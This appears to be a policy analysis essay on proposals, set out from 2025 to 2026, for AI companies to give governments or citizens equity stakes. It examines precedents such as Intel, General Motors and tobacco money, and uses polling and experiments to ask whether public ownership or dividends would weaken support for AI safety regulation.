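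The charge that these proposals are cover for avoiding regulation fits OpenAI best up to the spring of 2026. The company called for oversight in general, then opposed SB 1047, asked Washington to replace state laws with voluntary cooperation, and supported the liability shield in the month it published its plan. The charge fits less well afterward, when OpenAI supported SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act. If OpenAI had meant the plan to spare it from regulation, it would have had less reason to ask Congress for mandatory rules five months later.

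Anthropic supported most of the state laws, opposed the moratorium and paid to elect people who would regulate it, which doesn't fit the claim that it offers money in place of rules. The October draft supports a different criticism, that Anthropic wants binding rules but would make them hard to enforce against itself. Anthropic asked for something similar in 2024, when it objected to penalties before any harm had occurred. A law like that draft could still replace stronger state rules, but the economic plan would have nothing to do with it.

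There is little evidence that the plans displaced any of these bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 eighteen months before OpenAI published its paper, and Illinois passed SB 315 afterward. When the companies opposed particular bills, they argued about innovation, national security and conflicting state rules, as companies did long before AI. Their arguments did not rely on wealth funds or capital accounts.

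It is still unclear why OpenAI changed its position. Its executives may, as Lehane says, have become more worried as its models improved. They may have expected a less friendly Congress and wanted a law passed first, or they may have accepted federal audits in exchange for getting rid of state rules. Any of these motives would explain OpenAI's endorsement of the FRONTIER Act. Its response to a bill that kept the federal audits, raised the fines and left stronger state laws in force would help distinguish them, because a company that mainly wanted preemption would have no reason to support such a bill.

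## How governments have responded, and whether a state that owns shares would regulate less

The US government was planning a national investment fund before any AI company published a social contract. Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14196*, gave his Treasury and Commerce secretaries 90 days from 3 February to plan a sovereign wealth fund. They had to recommend how to pay for it, what it should buy and who should run it, and work out whether Congress would have to pass a law. The order did not mention AI. According to Zuckerman, Trump speculated at the time that the fund could buy TikTok.

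The plan's main problem was money. Alaska and Norway save income from oil, but the United States runs a budget deficit of about 6% of its economic output, according to Patterson and Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The government would therefore have to borrow to buy shares. Semafor reported that officials gave up on the fund later in 2025 because of worries about the national debt. The government would not have to borrow if companies donated the shares.

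### The White House talks

Fortune (2026) reported that Altman first pitched Trump on the idea of donated shares in early 2025. By June 2026, White House officials had been discussing it with him for more than a year, according to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI's April paper therefore appeared during private talks about the same fund.

Trump publicly took up the idea on 5 June, telling reporters that AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the public and make Americans their partners. He said that if people benefited from AI, "they're going to like it better" (Semafor). Axios reported that Trump also said he and Sanders were not that far apart on economics, though Trump wanted the stakes to be voluntary. He promised to gather "the top 12 or 15 executives" soon to talk about giving something back.

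Most of those executives did not want to give up shares. Microsoft's and Meta's leaders showed little enthusiasm for the idea, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not discussed it with the White House. Republican senators were doubtful too, and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called it a "head-scratcher". A lobbyist told Semafor that even the companies that praised the idea would probably do little to make it happen.

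OpenAI's proposal that it and its rivals each give a 5% stake became public on 2 July. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) credits the story to the Financial Times, which cited two people familiar with the talks. Tom's Hardware added that the talks were still conceptual and that the shares would go into a vehicle modeled on Alaska's fund. That same week, Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" for AI.

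Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, tracks the government's shareholdings and judges them by whether the industry matters to national security and whether private investors are failing to fund it. A rare-earth mine can pass both tests, but OpenAI fails the second because investors have given it tens of billions of dollars. Hillman has called a stake in OpenAI closer to political insurance than to industrial policy. Mallaby suspects that Altman also has a commercial motive, to show investors that the government is on OpenAI's side and will steer contracts toward it.

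### Children's accounts or a national fund

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in newborns' Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Altman had first imagined a mixture of the two.

The choice between a national fund and children's accounts would affect who has a conflict of interest. In a national fund, the government would own the shares, so it would profit when the companies grew and might be able to vote as a shareholder. In children's accounts, families would own the shares. The government would gain no say over the companies and no direct profit from them, but millions of parents would have a reason to care about the share price. The accounts would also leave out adults, including those who lose their jobs.

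Congress would have to act in either case. The accounts can legally hold only index funds, so Congress would have to change the law before they could hold anything else. The American Action Forum explains that for a national fund, Congress would have to create the fund, name an agency to hold the shares, and decide how to invest the money, when to sell and how to spend the proceeds. Companies that oppose the idea and senators who distrust it would have several chances to stop it.

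### The August report and the new Congress

The Congressional Research Service described the options for Congress on 28 August without recommending one. The government already uses share purchases, loans, revenue sharing and special voting rights in its dealings with companies, and an AI stake might follow any of these models or none. The report also mentioned a proposal for a self-regulatory body for AI, like the one brokers have worked under for decades, that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator.

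The report's warnings were mostly financial. Canals, railways and the early internet all attracted too much investment before prices crashed, and AI might do the same. More government money for AI could divert capital from other industries. The risk is different for donated shares, which cost the government nothing, but a crash would still shrink the fund just as tax revenue was falling and more people needed help.

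The talks have not produced an announced agreement with any AI developer. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. That may help Sanders' bill, though Trump could veto it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Representative Casar, who proposed the tax on tokens, has instead named a ban on AI that builds better AI as his priority for the new session. If other Democrats share that priority, Congress could consider binding limits on AI before government ownership of shares.

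### What other governments want from their stakes

In 2026 Britain launched a £500 million fund to invest in British AI startups and make the country less dependent on foreign AI. The fund uses public money to buy shares in young companies that need it, whereas under OpenAI's plan rich companies would give shares to the public. At about £7 per resident, the fund is too small to pay a meaningful dividend even if the startups did well, and it isn't meant to. But a government that has paid to build up an industry has a reason to hesitate before restricting it.

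Saudi Arabia has gone further and built its own AI company, HUMAIN. The state-controlled oil company Saudi Aramco bought 49% of it on 1 November, and the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund kept the other 51%, according to *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026). HUMAIN is developing an Arabic language model and wants 3 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030. Any Saudi agency that regulates HUMAIN will be regulating a company owned almost entirely by the state.

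Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, by contrast, has bought shares in Anthropic as an ordinary investor, most recently in a $65 billion funding round (Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*). A foreign government therefore already profits from the growth of an American AI developer in which the US government owns no shares.

China uses its stakes in AI companies partly to control them. Government venture funds have invested in these companies for more than a decade, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the investments often come with rights over decisions. Since 2021 a state-backed investor has owned only 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, but it has named one of the subsidiary's directors. China also regulates AI strictly and makes companies register public chatbots with its internet regulator. A state can therefore own shares and still impose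 rules. But much of China's control serves to restrict political speech, which is not what Sanders or Altman wants from public ownership.

### The case for each side

A government that owns shares in AI companies would lose money by delaying a dangerous model. Axios noted that the government's interest in the companies' growth would fit with Trump's preference for light regulation. Mallaby adds that helping a company could harm the national interest, or even national security, and that Congress should write rules against such conflicts.

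Sanders and other supporters of public ownership expect votes and board seats to let the government step in early. But owning shares could both help a government learn more about a dangerous model and make it lose more by stopping it.

The size of the stake affects both arguments, because a larger stake gives the government more power over the company and more to lose from safety rules. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a government with 5% of the company would lose about $4.3 billion, or roughly five hours of federal spending. Few officials would leave a dangerous model on the market to save that. If all the holdings in Sanders' $7 trillion fund fell by 10%, the loss would be $700 billion, or five weeks of federal spending. But the fund could block many company decisions, while a 5% owner could block almost none.

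The government already gains when AI companies prosper, even without owning shares, because it collects 21% of their taxable profits. It still regulates profitable companies all the time. Owning shares differs from collecting taxes because officials can see the shares lose value on the day they announce a restriction.

### What happened at Intel

The August 2025 agreement with Intel is the closest American precedent. Congress had set aside grants for Intel to build chip factories, and the Trump administration turned $8.9 billion of unpaid awards into shares at $20.47 each. According to Intel, the government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. These terms give the government almost none of the influence that supporters of public ownership want.

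One term of the government's agreement with Intel does give the company a reason to keep control of its factories. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, the government can buy another 5% of Intel's shares at $20 each. At recent prices, that would be very cheap for the government and costly for the other shareholders. An agreement with an AI developer could use a similar term for safety, for example by doubling the public's stake if the company released a model without an audit.

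In return for its shares in Intel, the administration dropped conditions on $2.2 billion in grants that the company had already received. Those conditions had let the government take money back or share in high profits. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, observed that grants carry conditions that these shares lack. Shares did replace enforceable duties in this case, as critics of the AI plans fear, but those duties concerned public money rather than product safety. The government has also done well financially, with its stake worth $42 billion by July.

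The deal also followed a threat. Swanson reported in *How Lutnick is using government power to pressure private companies* that Trump had said Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, should resign because of his ties to Chinese companies. Weeks later Tan signed the agreement and kept his job. An outsider cannot tell whether officials dropped a real security concern because they got the shares or never had a serious one, and private deals create this problem even when the officials are honest.

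Afterward the government promoted Intel. Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips, according to a New York Times report that Mallaby described. By the summer of 2026 Intel's share price had risen almost 400%, far more than other chipmakers' share prices. But the government had wanted a strong American chipmaker long before it owned any shares, so Lutnick might have made the calls anyway. The case is also weak evidence on whether a state that owns shares regulates more leniently, because Intel does not need safety approval to sell an ordinary new chip.

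Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. But if a president owns shares in a company that his administration partly owns and promotes, his private interest aligns with the government's. A lawsuit against Intel argues that only Congress can authorize the government to become a part-owner of a listed company. A House bill would approve such investments retroactively.

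The Intel deal is one of about 30 such deals, which were worth a total of $26.7 billion when the government made them. The Commerce Department made 17, and other agencies made the rest. Roytburg found that the government publishes no complete list, so the best public record is Hillman's. When Congress paid for the bank rescues of 2008, it created a special inspector general who reported every quarter. The present holdings have no such inspector. If the government also took shares in AI companies without a complete public list or a similar inspector, the public would find it hard to check whether officials had favored companies the government partly owned.

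### General Motors and the faulty ignition switch

The US government owned about 60% of General Motors after its 2009 bankruptcy, and also regulated the cars' safety. In 2010 the federal auto safety agency decided not to investigate why airbags were failing to open in some GM cars. The cause was an ignition switch that could slip and cut the power. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, two months after the government sold its last shares, and later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

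The agency had also declined to open an investigation in 2007, when the government owned no GM shares. GM had hidden what its engineers knew about the switch, and the agency's staff had misunderstood how the airbags worked. The timing is suspicious, and ownership may have made officials less eager to look again, but nobody has shown that it did. Owning most of the company did not help the government learn about a deadly defect that some employees already knew about. The Treasury had chosen to stay out of GM's daily business, and a shareholder that does so learns little that other investors don't.

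### Public power plants, tobacco money and oil royalties

David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned facilities in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). American cities own many power plants, hospitals and water utilities, which must obey the same environmental laws as private ones. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, and regulators were 20% less likely to fine them when they did. Public water utilities also violated the Safe Drinking Water Act more often than private ones.

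The study offers several explanations. A city utility may need politicians' approval to raise prices and pay for new equipment. It can ask those politicians to complain to the regulator. A fine on a city takes money from taxpayers, so it punishes the people the law is supposed to protect.

Little of this applies to a company in which the public owns 5%. OpenAI would still be a private business with private managers, and its other owners would bear 95% of any fine. The comparison fits Sanders' fund better. If the government fined a company $1 billion, the public would bear half the loss through its shares. But private investors would bear the other half, and they would push the company to avoid the next fine.

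Governments that come to depend on an industry's payments can end up protecting it, as American states did with tobacco. In 1998 the country's largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. The payments fall when the companies sell fewer cigarettes. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris, one of those companies, to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict against it. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states, and more than 30 state attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond.

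The settlement also gave states a reason to protect the big companies from small ones. If the companies in the settlement lost customers to companies outside it, a state could lose part of its payment unless it made the outside companies set money aside as well. The states passed laws requiring this. A contract between Washington and the leading AI developers could have the same effect if the public's payments depended on those developers' market share.

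Yet the states kept regulating tobacco. Most of them raised cigarette taxes, many banned smoking in restaurants and workplaces, and the proportion of adults who smoke has fallen by more than half since the settlement. The money made states reluctant to see the companies fail, but they were still willing to discourage smoking, partly because a higher cigarette tax also raises revenue. A ban on an AI model would reduce harm without raising revenue.

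States came to depend on the tobacco money because it arrived regularly. They spent it each year, and some borrowed against future payments. Shares that pay no dividends create less dependence, at least until a government starts selling them to pay for its programs. A tax on AI use, which several critics of public ownership prefer, would be more like the tobacco payments, because a government would lose revenue whenever it restricted that use.

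Offshore oil is the closest parallel for how a government might organize itself. Until 2010, one federal agency, the Minerals Management Service, collected billions of dollars a year from oil companies and also inspected their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers, a presidential commission concluded that the agency had let revenue take priority over safety. The administration split up the agency so that the officials who collected the money would not also inspect the rigs.

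The Commerce Department now combines such roles. It made the Intel deal and houses the testing center CAISI, and in June Trump put Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in charge of the export controls on Anthropic's models. If the department also held shares in AI companies, Lutnick could be their promoter, part-owner and regulator. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the shares to a separate body that has no contact with the testers, but then the testers couldn't learn what the shareholder knows. Access to that information is one of the main reasons to want a board seat.

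### Pressure without shares

In June 2026 the government showed that it can restrain AI developers without owning any part of them. It ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models, including Fable 5, away from foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended access to the models. Later that month OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June, two days before the news of OpenAI's offer.

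Altman had pitched the idea behind the 5% more than a year earlier, although those dates make it look like a response to the pressure. After Altman's pitch, the administration still asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and it lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, which had offered no shares. One month is too short to rule out favoritism, particularly as the government had not accepted anything from OpenAI.

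Chip exports are a more troubling precedent. In spring 2025 the US government restricted sales of certain AI chips to China for reasons of national security. Officials said in July that they would allow the sales again. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from those sales, and it issued the export licenses they needed. Since officials had announced the change before the deal, the money may not have changed their minds. But the government still charged the companies for permission under a security rule, even though it owned no shares in either.

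The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also shows that a government can press a company hard for reasons other than public safety. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

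In that dispute, Anthropic wanted limits on the use of its technology and the government wanted none. An administration with enough shareholder votes could have told the company to drop those limits, whereas Sanders imagines public shareholders stopping a reckless company.

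## Whether the public would accept money in place of rules

In June, Trump predicted that people would like AI better if they benefited from it. Axios reported that some industry leaders also thought public ownership would improve AI's image. If they are right, offers of money could weaken regulation without any private deal, because voters who receive a dividend might stop asking for safety rules. Polls, experiments and elections provide some evidence on whether that happens.

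### Support for rules and support for shares

Most polls on AI cover either safety rules or money. The polling company Verasight asked the same 1,690 American adults about both on 18 and 19 June 2026, just as Sanders introduced his bill. Majorities in both parties wanted safety rules and money, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

| Proposal | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
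|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety test results | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Independent reviewers must examine the most powerful models | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Government can block the release of a risky system | 81% | 83% | 80% |
| Companies must transfer half their stock to a public fund | 69% | 82% | 59% |

If 81% of people support one policy and 69% support another, at least 50% must support both. So at least about half of the public wanted both a government able to block a dangerous model and a public fund that owns half of each AI company. These people evidently don't think a government has to choose between the two.

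Democrats and Republicans also disagree less about the rules than about the shares. They differed by 3 points on blocking a release and by 23 points on the stock transfer. A politician who wants support from both parties' voters would do better to propose testing than a fund.

But Verasight did not ask whether a payment would change anyone's mind about testing. The stock transfer it asked about would also be compulsory, so someone could support it and still reject a voluntary gift of 5% as far too small.

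Other polls also find broad support for regulation. In *AI poll results* (2026), a YouGov survey from April, about three-quarters of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and only 4% wanted less. Just 13% strongly supported letting the federal government block state AI laws. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers.

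Anthropic found much the same in its own survey, in which over 70% of Americans thought the government should play a role in regulating AI. When it asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm, and 44% chose putting safety before growth. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April would have reduced companies' liability for harm.

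### How wording changes the answers

Verasight's questions on safety rules made people take a side. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 54.8% strongly supported a requirement to publish test results, 34.4% supported it and 10.8% opposed it, which adds up to 100% and leaves nobody undecided. Another question asked who should have the final say when the government and a company disagree over safety, and it allowed people to answer that they weren't sure. On that question, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% weren't sure. Some of the 89% who supported publishing test results probably had no firm opinion either.

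Verasight also mentioned Sanders to a random part of the sample to test the effect of his name. Support for the stock transfer fell from 69% to 64% overall, and from 59% to 48% among Republicans. But the proportion who strongly supported it rose by 3 points, according to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*. The survey question, which Gizmodo printed, described a law that would make AI companies give half of their shares to a publicly owned fund. It did not mention that the fund would vote on company decisions or that investors might put less money into AI. As The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* observed, people tend to like redistribution more in the abstract than in its details.

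The format of a survey question also affects how much support a policy gets. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* let people tick any of seven ideas. The most popular, at only 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centers that would pay every American a dividend. Free retraining got 37.3%, easier access to unemployment benefits 36.3%, and an end to tax breaks for data centers 35.9%. A dividend funded by a tax is a milder policy than taking half of a company, so its lower score probably reflects the format, since agreeing with a proposal takes less conviction than picking it from a list. Even so, only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

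Support shrinks further when pollsters ask voters to rank AI against other issues. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% of voters named AI as one of the country's two most important issues, compared with 8% for crime and 6% for the environment. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI ranked higher in Blue Rose Research polls, ahead of climate change, guns and abortion.

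This low priority gives critics of the companies their best argument from the polls. If most voters support testing but few will vote on it, a company only has to offer them something they care about more, not persuade them that testing is a bad idea. When Blue Rose Research (2026) asked voters what kind of change they most wanted, 65% chose help with basic economic needs, such as better health care funding, fairer taxes and cheaper groceries. A large AI dividend would help with those needs, but a 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each person only about $5 a year.

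### What people think of the companies

An offer of money is less persuasive when people distrust whoever makes it. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought the rules AI companies propose for themselves are a genuine attempt to protect the public, while 43% thought those rules mainly benefit the companies. Anthropic had published its testing framework about a week earlier, and most people had probably not read it, so the question measures suspicion of the industry more than opinions of any particular plan.

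That suspicion extends to companies with good reputations. Anthropic ranked 15th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a survey of the reputations of the most visible brands, which Axios (2026) published in May. A month later, while the government was restricting Anthropic's models, Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe. 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

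In the same reputation survey, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a gap of 1 point in 2024. This suggests a difficulty for OpenAI, because Democrats are also more supportive of public ownership and so more likely to welcome the stake in AI companies that it is offering.

Distrust of technology companies in general has grown. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters called big technology companies a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the reverse. In 2019, 35% chose technology companies and 58% chose government.

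### Experiments on voluntary action

Researchers can test whether an offer changes people's minds by choosing at random who hears about it. Polls can't show this, because the people who have heard about the offer may differ in other ways from those who haven't. Researchers have run such experiments on environmental policy, where companies often take voluntary steps that legislators might otherwise require. In *Voluntary Regulation*, Inaraja Vera (2025) notes the criticism that voluntary programs discourage mandatory rules.

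*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether voluntary action by companies weakens support for government rules among voters, activists and government officials, three groups that push for environmental laws. Participants learned about voluntary programs in which companies limited their environmental harm. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. One possible explanation, from *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), is that people come to think the private sector is already handling the problem.

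Six experiments from 2019 measured how much support a carbon tax of $40 per ton loses when people can choose something easier. The easier option was a *nudge*, a small change that steers people without forcing them. In this case, electric companies would enroll customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

In the first experiment, 201 people decided whether to adopt the tax. Support for the tax was 70% when it was the only option and 55% when the nudge was also available, though people could choose both. A follow-up with 800 people found drops of about 8 points, which were too small to rule out chance. Later experiments found larger effects. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, about half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, 76% supported the tax when they considered it first, but only 59% did when they considered the nudge first.

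A further experiment helps predict what might happen with AI. The researchers offered some of its 802 participants the energy nudge and others a nudge that enrolled workers in a pension plan. The energy nudge cut support for the carbon tax from 45% to 26%, while the pension nudge left it at 44%. People stopped supporting the tax only when the easier option addressed the same problem.

A public fund addresses lost income, while a safety test addresses dangerous models. If people see these as separate problems, a fund should do little to reduce support for testing, just as the pension nudge did little to reduce support for the carbon tax. A fund could do more to weaken support for a compulsory tax on AI companies, which also aims to share the gains. Voluntary audits and promises to report accidents are more likely to weaken support for safety laws, because they address the same danger. By this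 reasoning, critics should worry less about OpenAI's fund than about the voluntary parts of its safety proposals.

However, people may not distinguish between the problems. Many voters may feel only that "something should be done about AI", and a fund could satisfy them as well as a testing law would.

Other differences suggest the effect would be weaker for AI than for the environment. A carbon tax raises people's bills, so they have a reason to prefer an alternative, but most would expect AI companies to pay for safety tests. The voluntary environmental programs worked best when whole industries joined, and most AI companies have shown little interest in giving away shares. Also, a nudge is a government policy, and people may be warier of an offer from a company they distrust.

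In the last of the six experiments, researchers prevented the effect by telling people that the nudge would reduce emissions only slightly. Support for the carbon tax rose from 60% to 72%, and people still liked the nudge. Telling voters how little a 5% stake in OpenAI would pay them might work the same way.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on AI. Verasight randomly varied only whether people saw Sanders' name. A better test would tell one group about a voluntary stake and what it would pay, a second about a compulsory fund, a third about voluntary audits, and a fourth nothing. It would then ask everyone whether the government should be able to block a dangerous model. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in support from 81% to 76%, researchers would need about 1,050 people in each group. That would cost more than an ordinary poll, but much less than many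 projects OpenAI and Anthropic already fund.

### Opinion since the plans appeared

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania (2026) surveyed Americans before and after the companies published their main plans. It apparently asked whether the government regulates AI "too little", "about the right amount" or "too much". In February and March 2026, 65% of 1,330 people answered "too little". In June and July, 68% of 1,320 people did. Among Republicans, the figure rose from 53% to 58%.

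A rise of 3 points could be chance in samples of this size, but a large fall would have shown up, so the plans did not cause a collapse in demand for rules. Demand could still have risen slightly more without them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April, and the government restricted the company's models in June. News like this may have worried people while the plans reassured them, and two surveys can't separate these effects.

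Many people may also not have heard of the plans. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% recognized ChatGPT, but only 51% recognized Claude. People who haven't heard of Claude are unlikely to know its developer's views on capital accounts. Nobody has received a dividend yet, so pollsters can't yet measure how people would behave once the money started to arrive. Alaskans, for example, get a check every year, and they may feel differently about oil companies than they would if the checks had only been proposed.

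Public opinion on data centers is limited early evidence of how people respond to promises from AI companies. In March, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a pledge at the White House to build their own energy infrastructure so that households would not pay for it. In the summer, RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reported that 48% thought new data centers were bad for the country and 22% thought they were good. In a Gallup poll from about the same time, half of those worried about data centers in their area named the drain on resources such as water and electricity, while only 14% mainly objected to AI itself. The pledge did not persuade the public to support data centers, though opposition might have been higher without it.

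### The midterms and the lawsuit

Voters could act on these opinions in the congressional elections of November 2026. The newsletter Transformer judged afterward that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, that groups favoring AI safety had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Leading the Future, the main industry group, had begun the year with about $100 million, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*.

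The election result is weak evidence about whether voters would accept money in place of rules, though it does not suggest that they had become content to leave AI companies alone. Democrats won by wide margins across the country, and in Transformer's view AI had decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. The election also did not simply set the public against the industry, because Anthropic, an AI company, had given $20 million to one of the safety groups.

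Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers, according to WilmerHale. Money can help with job losses and bills. A candidate who won by promising to lower electricity bills could keep that promise by making data centers pay for their own power, without voting for a safety test. But a parent who worries about what a chatbot tells a child would gain little from a share in the company.

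Nine days after the election, four advocacy groups sued the largest AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division) to stop them from developing or releasing new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) filed in a San Francisco court under California's law against unfair business practices. As evidence, they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could one day destroy humanity.

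Those warnings helped the companies argue for a new social contract, but the groups use them to demand a complete halt, which no dividend could satisfy. The groups are not a sample of the public, and people who already wanted AI stopped were unlikely to change their minds over an investment fund. But Malhotra and his colleagues found that modest voluntary programs could soften activists' demands too. These activists still asked for a halt after seeing seven months of company proposals, including Anthropic's request for binding tests.
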